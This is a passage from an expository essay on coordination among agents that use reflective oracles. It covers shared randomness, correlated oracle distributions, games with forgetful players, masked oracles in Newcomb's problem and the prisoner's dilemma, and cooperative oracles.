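Since the players' tables are nearly the same, so are the ends of their segments, and R usually falls in the same segment for everyone. A large c concentrates the probability on the best combinations, but it also magnifies the differences between the tables. Let n be the number of players, m the number of combinations, and D the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Taylor shows that the players lose at most m/(ec) because they sometimes draw a combination that isn't the best, and at most nm(exp(2cε) − 1)D because they sometimes draw different ones. Here e is the constant 2.718. With a suitable c, the total is at most

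4m√(nεD/e).

This bound goes to zero as the noise does, so shared randomness is enough for near-optimal play in every game of this kind. But it is weak in practice. For the X and Y game with ε = 0.0001, it allows a loss of 0.19, about ten times the bound for the common cutoff. With three players who have ten actions each, there are 1,000 combinations of actions. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the noise would have to be below about 0.0000000006 for the bound to guarantee a loss of less than 0.1.

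Part of this weakness comes from the segments, since R can fall near any of their many boundaries. In *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016) study two people who each draw from their own probability distribution and use shared randomness to try to draw the same item. They credit Andrei Broder with a method for the case where each person has a set of items and must pick from it with equal probability. The two share a random ordering of all the items, and each picks the first one that belongs to their own set. If each set has ten items and nine are in both, they pick the same item 9/11 of the time, or about 82%, compared with 9% if they drew independently.

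A later method, which covers unequal probabilities, keeps the chance of different picks to at most 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. Bavarian and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound in general. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so using this method instead of the segments could remove the factor m from Taylor's second term, but not from her first.

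### What this means for reflective oracles

Taylor's proofs don't involve an oracle, but Claim 1 needs only two premises: the players choose independently given what they observe, and the first player's probability of choosing Y is continuous in u. Agents with a reflective oracle satisfy the first because Fallenstein and colleagues stipulate that separate calls to the oracle are independent. In the noisy game, they also satisfy the second, whatever the oracle answers. Suppose the world program shows each agent a reading, and each reading leads to a different query. Even if the oracle answered no for every reading below 1 and yes for every reading above it, the noise would make each agent's overall probability of choosing Y rise gradually with u. Claim 1 therefore holds for every reflective oracle, so no rule for choosing among the oracles can avoid the loss.

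If the agents see u exactly, a well-chosen oracle solves the game. It can lead both agents to X when u is below 1 and to Y when u is above 1, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. But the oracle's answers must then jump at u = 1. Taylor notes that Claim 1 holds even without noise if the players' policies vary continuously with u.

Only three ways of assigning an equilibrium to each u are continuous, and each gives a poor outcome for some u. If the agents always choose X, they lose 1 when u is 2. If they always choose Y, they lose 1 when u is 0. If they play the mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses Y with probability 1/(1 + u), they lose 4/3 when u is 2. So oracles that vary continuously with the payoffs may lead to poor outcomes, and for some other machines no such oracles exist, as the second section showed.

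Taylor was interested in continuity because she wanted to derive good joint behaviour from a condition that each agent could meet separately. Another of her posts, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, compares two standards for the policy of an agent that remembers nothing and acts only on its current observation. A policy is *globally optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility from the start, which is the standard that updateless decision theory (UDT) uses. It is *locally optimal* if every action it might take is best by causal decision theory (CDT) when the rest of the policy stays fixed. Since the agent may not know which situation it is in, it weights each possible situation by how often it expects to be in it, a rule called the self-indication assumption (SIA).

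Taylor proves that every globally optimal policy is also locally optimal. Suppose a policy sometimes takes an action that isn't locally the best. Moving a small amount of probability from that action to a better one raises the expected utility by roughly the size of the improvement times the expected number of times it applies, so the original policy was not globally optimal. Taylor later found that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already proved the same result.

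The reverse is false. When u is 2, the game is the one from the third section, where always choosing X is locally optimal, because it is a Nash equilibrium, but isn't the best policy. Suppose the two players try to move from one to the other by gradually raising the probability s with which each chooses Y. With separate draws, they average

2s² + (1 − s)².

The average payoff is 1 when s is 0. It falls to 2/3 when s is 1/3, returns to 1 only when s is 2/3, and reaches 2 when s is 1. Players who accepted only small improvements would never leave X. Taylor expected a "valley of bad policies" like this one to hinder attempts to move from a local to a global optimum. If the players acted on one shared draw, their average payoff would be 1 + s, which increases with s. She suggested that shared randomness might help for this reason, though she didn't prove that agents optimising separately would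 then reach the best outcome.

### Whether the worst case matters

A Bayesian might object that the players have no reason to want a guarantee for every u. With a prior (a probability distribution over the possible values of u), they can aim to do well on average. Taylor agrees that they then don't need random numbers.

Suppose that u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 and that ε is 0.01. The plan with a fixed cutoff at 1 goes wrong only when u is within 0.01 of 1, so it loses about 0.0033 on average. The plan with a random cutoff loses about 0.0042. The agents make different choices equally often under both plans, but the random cutoff is sometimes needlessly far from 1.

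The averaging argument in the previous section shows that no random plan can beat every fixed plan on average. Work on teams in control theory reaches the same conclusion. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) points out that a team with common randomness has a convex set of policies whose extreme points are deterministic. *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) concludes that a team should play deterministically even when common randomness is available.

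A commenter called gjm argued that R helps because the players share it and an adversary who picks u can't see it, and that the result isn't really about randomness. Without an adversary, the players could average over u. If they cared about the worst case in everything, they would have to consider the worst R as well as the worst u, and R wouldn't help them. Claim 2 takes the worst case over u but the average over R, which is natural if an adversary picks u without knowing R.

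When there really is an adversary, sharing randomness can help a lot. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) describes the *team-maxmin equilibrium*, in which teammates who randomise separately guarantee themselves as much as they can against an adversary who may know their strategies. According to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), sharing randomness can multiply that guarantee by up to m^(n−2), where n is the number of players, including the adversary, and m is now the number of actions each player has. In the previous section, Ada and Bertrand doubled their chance of beating the Devil by sharing a coin, the largest gain possible for three players with two actions each. For three teammates with ten actions each, sharing randomness can make the guarantee up to 100 times higher.

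Taylor replied to gjm that there are reasons to care about the worst case even without a literal adversary. Her post compares the plan to Quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item, separating the rest into smaller and larger items, and then sorting each part the same way. If Quicksort always picks the first item, sorting an already ordered list of 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons. If it picks items at random, it needs about 11,000 on average, whatever order the list is in. A programmer who knew which orders were likely could do better than picking at random, but the random version is simpler and still works when the programmer's expectations are wrong.

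Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original paper on reflective oracles, argued in a comment on Taylor's post that people usually can't specify their true prior because it would be hopelessly difficult to work with. A Bayesian who accepts this might still want to prove that a method does well on average under the true prior. Since the proof can't use any details of that prior, the method has to work in almost any environment, which generally requires randomness. He added that nobody knows what correlations an environment contains, whether or not one calls them an adversary.

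Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that even a Bayesian with an explicit prior could have a use for randomness, because the environment might contain an adversary that examines the player's decision procedure and returns the input on which it does worst. The argument for fixed plans assumes that the probabilities of different values of u don't depend on the plan, but with such an adversary they would. In the example above, an adversary who knew the fixed cutoff could set u to 1 and make the players lose 0.5, while one who couldn't see R could make players with a random cutoff lose only about 0.047. The random cutoff is therefore better on average if the probability of such an adversary is above about 0.2%. Wei Dai thought that a Bayesian should give the possibility significant weight, but he said that nobody yet knows how to derive that weight from a general prior that favours simple explanations,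 so theorists have to add the adversary as an assumption.

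## Ways to share the randomness

The players in Taylor's noisy game could coordinate because they both saw the number R, which came from outside any oracle. In 2017, a year before she published that game, Taylor had tried to build shared randomness into the oracle itself. Agents can also keep the ordinary oracle and share a random choice in other ways, such as reusing one draw or storing random numbers before they separate.

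### An oracle that draws all its answers together

A separate probability for each query is enough to describe an ordinary reflective oracle. Taylor replaced these probabilities with an *oracle distribution*, a joint distribution over lists that each contain one answer for every machine, such as "swerve" for driver 1 and "go straight" for driver 2. The oracle draws one list at random and gives every machine its answer from that list, so the answers can be correlated.

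Taylor also changed the queries. Each machine writes a query with a finite list of options and a rule for scoring them. The scores can depend on the answers that other machines get. The oracle must return an option with the highest expected score (the *argmax*), and if several options tie, it may return any of them. An agent can therefore ask directly which action is best, without a comparison machine and its biased coin, so choosing among ten actions takes one query instead of nine.

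An oracle distribution is reflective if every answer a machine might get is still a best option *after conditioning on the machine getting that answer*. To check an answer, we throw out the lists in which the machine gets a different answer, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and recalculate the expected scores.

Take the version of Chicken in which a driver who swerves always gets 2. Suppose the oracle tosses a fair coin to decide which driver swerves, and the other goes straight. For driver 1, the check gives:

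| Driver 1's answer | What driver 2 then does | Payoff from swerving | Payoff from going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Goes straight | 2 | 0 |
| Go straight | Swerves | 2 | 3 |

Both answers are correct, and the same holds for driver 2, so the distribution is reflective. If we checked the answers without conditioning, driver 2 would swerve half the time in both rows. Going straight would then give driver 1 only 1.5 on average, so "go straight" would be a wrong answer. With conditioning, it is correct because a driver told to go straight can infer that the other driver has been told to swerve.

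Taylor had to add the restriction that a machine's query can't depend on that machine's own answer. Without it, the oracle distribution would have to cover the machine L, which does the opposite of what the oracle answers about it, and no such distribution could be reflective. An ordinary reflective oracle handles L by answering at random. But once we condition on a yes, L is certain to output 0, so the yes was wrong, and a no is wrong for the same reason.

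Machines can still refer to each other in a circle, as the players in Matching Pennies do. Write HT for the outcome in which the first player shows heads and the second shows tails. The first player, who wants to match, gets correct answers only if HH is at least as likely as HT, and TT at least as likely as TH. The second player gets correct answers only if HT is at least as likely as TT, and TH at least as likely as HH. Together these give

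HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH,

so all four outcomes have probability 1/4. In this game, Taylor's oracle has to toss two independent fair coins, even though the definition would allow it to correlate them.

### Why correlated reflective distributions exist

Taylor's existence proof gives each machine its own die, which the oracle rolls independently to choose the machine's answer. The dice together determine which options in each query are best, and the update rule can replace a machine's die with any die that lands only on the best options in its query. This rule meets the requirements of Kakutani's theorem, so there is a set of dice that the rule can leave unchanged. Since the dice are independent, learning one machine's answer gives no information about the others. The machine's query doesn't depend on its own answer either, so conditioning on that answer changes nothing and the answers remain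 correct.

When the machines are players in a game, the distribution from this proof is just a Nash equilibrium. The correlated distributions come from a second theorem, which states that the reflective distributions form a convex set. This means that if the oracle tosses a coin to choose between two reflective distributions, the result is also reflective. In Chicken, for example, the oracle tosses a fair coin to choose between two pure equilibria.

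To prove this, suppose a machine gets a certain answer. If only one of the two distributions can give that answer, conditioning on it reveals which distribution the oracle is using, and the answer is correct under that distribution. If both can give it, conditioning produces a weighted average of the two conditional distributions. The answer scores at least as well as every other option under each of them, so it also does under their weighted average.

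Ordinary reflective oracles don't have this property. Averaging an oracle with which the machine S always outputs 0 and one with which it always outputs 1 gave a wrong answer at the threshold 0.25. In Taylor's framework, we can replace S with two machines that each try to match the other's output, and add a third that queries whether the first outputs 1 with probability above 0.25. The oracle can then toss a fair coin to choose between two lists. In one list, the first two machines output 0 and the third gets the answer no. In the other, the first two output 1 and the third gets the answer yes. The third machine gets a yes only when the first outputs 1, so the answer it gets is always correct after conditioning.

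A drawback of Taylor's oracle is that a program can no longer treat an answer as information about another program's overall probability, because the answer also depends on the draw. For example, the first machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 before the draw, so an ordinary reflective oracle would always answer yes to the third machine. Taylor's oracle answers no half the time.

### What the players gain

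Taylor notes that for any game with finitely many players and actions, the reflective distributions are exactly the correlated equilibria. Each player queries the oracle for the action with the highest expected utility, given the joint distribution of the other players' answers. Reflectivity then requires that a player who learns their own action can't gain by switching, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

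Nau and McCardle give an example, supplied by Aumann, in which such an oracle does better than any ordinary one. The row player chooses a capital letter and the column player a small one:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **B** | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **C** | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| **D** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is D and d, so every ordinary reflective oracle gives each player 7. A coin that both players can see doesn't help, because they would play D and d whatever it showed. But an oracle distribution can pick with equal probability among the six outcomes worth 10 to one player and 5 to the other, so each player averages 7.5. A row player who gets the answer A knows that the column player got b or c, with equal probability. A is then the best choice, giving 7.5 on average, compared with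 5 for B, 2.5 for C and 6 for D. This works because each player learns only its own answer. If the row player knew that the column player had chosen c, B would be better than A.

The convexity of the set also makes the players' behaviour less abrupt when a game changes. In *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, a follow-up to her first post, Taylor lets the queries depend continuously on some numbers, such as the payoffs of a game. Each setting of these numbers has a non-empty, convex set of reflective distributions. She proves that the correspondence from settings to distributions has a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of settings and reflective distributions for them converges, the limiting distribution is reflective for the limiting setting. An answer with positive probability in the limit has positive probability from some point in the sequence onwards.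 It is a best option at each of those points, and because expected scores vary continuously, it is also a best option in the limit.

In the game where matching on X pays 1 and matching on Y pays u, ordinary oracles have only three continuous ways to assign an equilibrium to each u, and each loses at least 1 somewhere. An oracle distribution could instead make both players choose Y with probability u/2 and both choose X otherwise. They always match, so neither has a reason to switch, and their average payoff is

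1 − u/2 + u²/2.

This is never more than 1/8 below max(1, u) if the players see u exactly. Taylor hoped that players could use this kind of continuity to reason about how their own policies affect the equilibrium they reach. She also conjectured that a computer could efficiently find approximately reflective distributions for a finite set of queries, as it can find correlated equilibria.

### An objection about infinitely many machines

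Taylor proved her theorems for a finite set of machines that provably halt. She thought the set could in principle include infinitely many machines, and ones that might run forever, as it does for ordinary reflective oracles. A researcher who posts as Diffractor later argued that the proof fails in this setting. Diffractor was trying to build an updateless version of AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its surroundings by weighing every computable hypothesis. Such an agent needs an oracle for infinitely many programs.

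Kakutani's theorem and its infinite-dimensional versions apply only to compact sets. Diffractor claimed that the distributions over all the ways of assigning 0 or 1 to infinitely many machines don't form a compact set under any natural topology (a mathematical definition of closeness). Diffractor said the same of distributions over the natural numbers. Diffractor called Taylor's post incorrect because she had not checked the theorem's preconditions, but accepted the result for finitely many players with finitely many moves.

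That exception covers every theorem Taylor stated. She lets an answer be any natural number, but each query lists only finitely many options. With ten machines and three options each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible lists of answers. An oracle distribution assigns each list a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the set of all such distributions is compact. Existence, convexity and the match with correlated equilibria still hold. Taylor mentioned an extension to infinitely many machines but did not carry it out, and it remains unproved.

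The objection also seems too strong in the infinite case. It is right about the natural numbers, because a sequence of distributions could put all the probability on 1, then on 2, then on 3 and so on, without ever approaching a distribution. But if every answer is yes or no, the answers form an infinite list of zeros and ones. The set of these lists is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and Prokhorov's theorem then implies that the set of distributions over them is compact too, under the usual definition of convergence. So compactness is not the obstacle in this case.

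The closed graph is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a machine makes one query after another and stops at the first yes, however late it comes. As the first yes moves later, the lists of answers converge to a list with no yes, and with that list the machine never stops. Its behaviour is therefore discontinuous at the limit. The ordinary existence proof avoids this by following each machine one step at a time, but that method relies on the answers being independent.

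In her later work, Taylor used only a finite set of machines that always halt. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses another joint distribution over answers, for queries about the probability of one machine's output given another's.

### Drawing one policy and reusing it

Diffractor had turned to joint distributions to solve a simpler problem, which is that an environment that queries an agent's policy twice gets two independent draws. Drawing one complete policy at the start and using it for every query would solve this, but a complete policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations, so writing it down could take infinite information.

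The environment can avoid this by *caching* the agent's actions. The first time it queries what the agent would do after certain observations, it draws an action with the policy's probabilities and records it. Later queries about the same observations return the recorded action. The results have the same probabilities as with a policy drawn in advance, because the entries that the environment never queries don't affect them.

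Caching works as long as the environment keeps its table of recorded actions from one turn to the next. But an AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle predicts its next observation by querying the oracle about the environment's next bit, because the environment might never stop if the agent ran it. The oracle's answer doesn't include the table. If the table's size on each turn has a computable limit, the agent can use further queries to recover the table and pass it on to the next turn.

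Diffractor knew of no solution for environments without such a limit. Suppose that on the third turn, with probability 1/10, an environment checks what the agent would do after one more observation, then after two, and so on forever, without producing an output. The oracle still supplies a next bit, because it divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so the agent goes on to the fourth turn. But the table would then have infinitely many entries, and no finite number of queries could copy them all. If the environment later checks one of these situations again, nothing ensures that the new action matches the old one.

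A single draw also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Diffractor treats each possible sequence of observations as a separate player and gives all the players the same utility function. The best deterministic policy is then a Nash equilibrium, but there can be worse equilibria, as in the coordination game where both players may choose X.

### Two copies of Alice against Bob

A stored draw is more valuable when an opponent punishes predictable behaviour. In the coffee-shop game, two copies of Alice gain 5 by meeting and lose 1 if Bob, who wants the opposite, picks the same shop. It is based on an example by Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, who showed that a game with a forgetful player need not have an equilibrium if the player randomises afresh at each decision. Alice can guarantee herself these average payoffs:

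| Alice's policy | Chance that the copies meet | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies go to a fixed shop | 1 | 4 |
| Each copy tosses its own fair coin | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| Both copies follow one fair coin that Bob can't see | 1 | 4.5 |

No policy with independent draws guarantees more than 4. Suppose each copy goes to the first shop with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. Bob does best to go there too, and Alice then gets 4p² + 5(1 − p)², which reaches its maximum of 4 when p is 1. If p is below 1/2, the same argument applies to the second shop.

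Bob can't keep Alice's average below 4.5. He does best by tossing a fair coin, but the copies can still average 4.5 by going to one agreed shop. If he favours one shop, they can do better by meeting at the other. *Imperfect-Recall Games* calls the difference between 4.5 and 4 the *duality gap*. It proves that a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss has a Nash equilibrium exactly when its duality gap is zero.

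The gap also shows how far the game is from having an equilibrium. Suppose Alice gets v on average under some pair of policies. She could get at least 4.5 by switching to her best response, so she could gain at least 4.5 − v. Bob could bring her down to 4 or less by switching to his, so he could gain at least v − 4. These two amounts add up to 0.5, so under any pair of policies at least one player can gain 0.25 or more by switching. A hidden shared coin closes the gap, because it lets Alice guarantee herself 4.5.

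Forgetting causes the same problem for a single person. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, but has forgotten the first choice. The shooter scores only by picking the same side both times while the goalkeeper guesses the other side. This game has a duality gap of 1, so it has no equilibrium. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) gives an example of a plan with a shared draw, in which the shooter picks left both times with probability one half and otherwise picks right both times. *Imperfect-Recall Games* confirms that the game has an equilibrium if the shooter can use this plan. It also proves that deciding whether a game with forgetful players has an equilibrium is computationally hard, so there is probably no quick way to tell in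 general.

Alice's game does have equilibria if each copy is a separate player that holds the other's action fixed. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove that every finite game has such equilibria, which they call *multiselves* equilibria. Under causal decision theory, a copy assumes that nothing else changes when it changes its own action, so an equilibrium always exists. Under the evidential version in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a player that changes its action in one situation assumes that it makes the same change whenever it is in that situation, and there may be no equilibrium. If Alice's copies can't tell themselves apart, evidential reasoning puts them back in the position of a team that chooses a single p.

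Taylor's oracle distribution can also give the copies shared randomness. If the copies and Bob are three separate players, one reflective distribution sends both copies to the same random shop and Bob to an independently chosen one. A copy that switched shops would get nothing, and Bob has no reason to switch because he is equally likely to find the copies at either shop. Alice gets 4.5, the most that any reflective distribution can give her, because Bob could always ignore the oracle's answer and go to the shop where the copies meet more often. But the definition also allows Bob's answer to reveal where the copies are going, so the distribution that sends all three to the same random shop is reflective too, and it gives Alice only 4.

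### Random numbers stored in advance

*Cached correlated randomization* gives Alice a hidden coin without changing the oracle. If she expects to face games like this one, she can generate a long series of random digits and memorise it before she is copied. In the first game, both copies read the first digit and go to the first shop if it is 0 and the second if it is 1. They use the next digit in the next game.

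The post calls this proposal "UDT1.2", as an addition to UDT1.1, a version of updateless decision theory. The discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* explains the earlier versions with another game. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, and an experimenter tells each of them to press one of two buttons. They each win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing otherwise. UDT1 considers only what follows if everyone who received a given instruction takes a given action. If Alice and Bob received different instructions, UDT1 can't easily prove that obeying wins $500, because that also depends on the other player. UDT1.1 compares complete rules for responding to instructions, so it can choose the rule "obey".

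UDT1.1 can't solve the coffee-shop game, though. Both copies of Alice have the same information, and a rule to toss a coin leads to two separate tosses. A stored digit is information that both copies have, so a rule can refer to it. An ordinary reflective oracle could then give answers to the copies' queries that depend on the digit, as it can when the world program gives several agents the result of the same coin toss.

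The digits have to stay secret from Bob. If he guesses the right shop with probability r, Alice gets 5 − r. Her payoff falls from 4.5 to 4.3 if he is right 70% of the time, and to 4 if he knows her list. She shouldn't reuse a digit that he could have worked out from an earlier game. The copies also have to stay at the same place in the list, and they might not if only one of them plays in some games.

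A commenter suggested calculating pseudo-random digits from the date and time, by a method simple enough to do in one's head, so that the copies would not need to memorise a list. But an opponent who has Alice's source code and a clock could calculate the same digits. Random digits that she generates after Bob has read her code don't have this weakness.

Alice must have foreseen that she would play such games, and the copies need a common past in which to store the digits. Two strangers with a reflective oracle meet neither condition. *Cached correlated randomization* says it is unclear how much the proposal matters, since nobody had fully specified how an updateless agent should behave towards other players.

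### Why defection remains

A shared draw can change what a player expects the others to do, but it can't justify a *strictly dominated* action, which is one that is worse than some particular alternative whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating whatever the other player does. Conditioning on an answer can only change how likely the other player is to cooperate, so "cooperate" is never a correct answer, however the two players' answers are correlated.

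Nau and McCardle reach the same result through bets. A player who cooperates implicitly accepts a bet that pays the payoff from cooperating minus what defecting would have given. This difference is always −1, so an outside observer could collect 1 from each player who cooperates without ever paying anything. They also show that correlated equilibrium excludes actions that make sense only if another player takes a dominated action. In one of their games, the column player's action R is worth choosing only if the row player chooses B, but B is strictly dominated, so both B and R have probability zero in any correlated equilibrium.

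*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that players who learn from repeated games often end up in correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria, but that this makes little difference in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* is by a writer who was once excited about reflective oracles as a foundation for game theory but lost some of that enthusiasm for this reason. The writer said that the players would do better than mutual defection only if the oracle had a "will of its own" that pulled them towards outcomes that are good for both.

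## Cooperation without shared randomness

Two other proposals aim for cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma while keeping the oracle's answers independent. In 2015, Taylor changed how an agent compares its actions, so that changing its own choice also changes what its copies do. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues let players use rules other than the best response, and looked for a reflective oracle that selects the best outcome those rules allow.

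### Newcomb's problem

Taylor tried her method on the prisoner's dilemma and on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

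Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box and taking both gives $1,000 more whatever that box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. An agent who does so has a 99% chance of finding the million, for an average of $990,000, while an agent who takes both has a 1% chance and averages $11,000. Some causal decision theorists, such as Joyce, reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides.

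The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The similarity is easy to see with oracle machines. In Taylor's version, the agent asks the oracle about its comparison machine E, as before, and takes both boxes if the answer is yes. The predictor makes a separate call with the same query and leaves the opaque box empty if the answer is yes. Let x be 1 if the agent gets a yes and 0 if not, and let y be the same for the predictor. The agent then receives

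$1,000 × x + $1,000,000 × (1 − y).

The predictor is always right if the oracle's answer is definite. If the oracle answered yes half the time, she would be right only half the time, because her call to the oracle and the agent's are independent.

The causal version of E changes x but not y, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking one. With the payments divided by $1,001,000, E outputs 1 with probability 0.5005. The oracle must therefore answer yes to both calls, and the agent gets $1,000.

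### Masking the oracle

Taylor's alternative changes the oracle's answer instead of the agent's output. A *masked oracle* is a copy of the oracle that gives a chosen answer to one query and behaves like the original on every other. The new comparison machine runs the whole world twice, once with a masked oracle that always answers yes to the agent's own query and once with one that always answers no. Like the old machine, it then compares the two utilities and tosses a biased coin.

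In Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes the same query as the agent, so the mask changes both answers. If the answer is fixed at yes, the agent takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and gets $1,000. If the answer is fixed at no, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. E now outputs 1 with probability about 0.001, so the real oracle must answer no, and the agent takes one box.

The same change makes copies cooperate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the causal comparison made E output 1, for defection, with probability 2/3. The masked comparison is between mutual defection, with utility 1/3, and mutual cooperation, with utility 2/3. E therefore outputs 1 with probability (1/3 − 2/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, and both copies cooperate. Two copies in the coordination game also choose Y with every reflective oracle, because the comparison is between both choosing Y and both choosing X.

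Masking doesn't make the agent copy every correlation in its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking is harmless. An agent using simple evidential decision theory wouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. If the world program assigns the lesion by a coin toss, a mask on the agent's query doesn't affect the coin, so an agent that enjoys smoking would smoke.

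But Taylor's machine compares only two policies, always yes and always no, and sometimes a random policy is better than both. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 2 and 3, two copies would compare always crashing with always swerving, so they would swerve and get 2 each. They could get 25/12 on average by each swerving independently with probability 5/6. When an environment queries a policy twice and pays 1 if the actions differ, always yes and always no both earn 0, so the oracle can answer yes with any probability. The agent may therefore take the same action every time and earn nothing. A causal agent in that environment always randomises evenly and earns 1/2 on average.

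### Copies with different source code

The masked comparison works only if both agents make exactly the same query. Suppose the second agent is a copy of the first, except that its comparison machine E has been rewritten as E′, for example by adding a line that does nothing. E′ behaves exactly as E does, but (E′, 1/2) is a different query from (E, 1/2), so masking one leaves the other unchanged. When the first agent compares its actions, the second agent's behaviour stays fixed, and defecting is again better by 1/3. The second agent's comparison has the same result, so they both defect.

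Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators to explain why this seems wrong. If one calculator shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, a working calculator of a different design on the other side of the world will too. They propose *functional decision theory*, under which an agent asks which output would have the best results if its decision procedure gave that output everywhere it runs. The theory treats the two differently written programs as one procedure, whereas a mask works on their text.

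An indirect prediction causes the same failure. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem asks the oracle about the agent's program A instead of about E, so her query is (A, 1/2). A consists of the query about E. The mask on (E, 1/2) changes the agent's action but not the answer the predictor gets, so taking both boxes again looks $1,000 better. The real oracle's answer to the predictor is correct, that A will take both, and the agent ends up with $1,000.

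Programs that read each other's code can be just as fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses CliqueBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two versions of CliqueBot with slightly different code therefore defect against each other.

The mask is usually not a reflective oracle, because it changes the answer to one query without changing the answers that should follow from it. Taylor considered instead using a second reflective oracle that gave the chosen answer to the agent's query and otherwise stayed close to the original. Such an oracle would also be right about rewritten copies and indirect predictors, but it may not exist. For example, if a machine always outputs 1, a reflective oracle cannot answer no when asked whether the machine outputs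 1 with probability above 1/2. E could cause the same problem, because once E favours cooperation, an oracle that directs the agent to defect is wrong about E.

Taylor hoped someone could design the comparison machines so that a suitable oracle always existed. She compared this with "playing chicken with the universe", a trick from decision theories based on formal proofs in which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. She didn't know whether the idea would work with probabilities.

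### Matching the other player's probability

Garrabrant's approach leaves the oracle's answers honest and changes the players' rules. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. A program can do this exactly by combining coin tosses with binary search. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and compares each digit with the corresponding digit of the opponent's probability. It stops at the first difference, after two queries on average, and cooperates if the random number is smaller than the opponent's probability.

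With the same payoffs as before, if the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first gets 1 + 2q − p on average. When two players match each other, every value of p = q from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Each player then gets 1 + p on average, which ranges from 1 when both always defect to 2 when both always cooperate.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, introduces a type of reflective oracle that would select full cooperation here. He developed it with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A *cooperative oracle* chooses among fixed points by a version of Pareto optimality, the condition that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. It can't change what the programs do or give false answers about them, so two causal agents, whose only fixed point is mutual defection, still defect.

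The second post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series describes the players' rules in terms of *fair sets*. A player's fair set contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. For the matching player, these are the outcomes where it cooperates no more often than its opponent. Each fair set must come from a rule that satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is in every player's fair set.

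To choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from the fair outcomes, one can keep those that are best for the first player, then the best of those for the second, and so on. This works because the set of fair outcomes is compact, so the best is always attained. When there are several Pareto-optimal outcomes, the procedure gives no reason to prefer the one it selects. For instance, if the first player has the matching player's fair set and the second always cooperates, the first considers any probability of its own cooperation fair. Every such outcome is Pareto optimal, because cooperating less makes the first player better off and the second worse off.

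Players can also disagree about what is fair without losing all the gains from cooperation. In another example from the post, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 2.1 to itself and 1.8 to the other. If it gets less than 2.1, it lets the other have at most 1.8 minus a tenth of the shortfall. With two such players, the only Pareto-optimal fair outcome is for both to cooperate with probability 23/30, or about 77%, and get about 1.77 each. Full cooperation would give each of them 2, but they get less because their demands conflict, and neither gains by demanding the larger share.

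### The jailer who wants long sentences

Pareto optimality can't select among outcomes if every program's preferences count. Suppose a jailer wants the two prisoners to spend as long as possible in jail but has no influence on what they do. When both prisoners cooperate more, they are better off and the jailer is worse off. Every value of p from 0 to 1 is therefore Pareto optimal for the three of them. Such a jailer always exists among all possible programs, because for every utility function some other program has the opposite one.

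The solution is to ignore players the prisoners don't depend on. In Diffractor's 2018 version, each player consists of a program that chooses an action and a program that calculates the player's utility. A player depends on itself, on any player that either of its programs may query the oracle about, and on everyone those players depend on. The prisoners depend on each other. The jailer depends on both prisoners, because calculating the jailer's utility requires their actions, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

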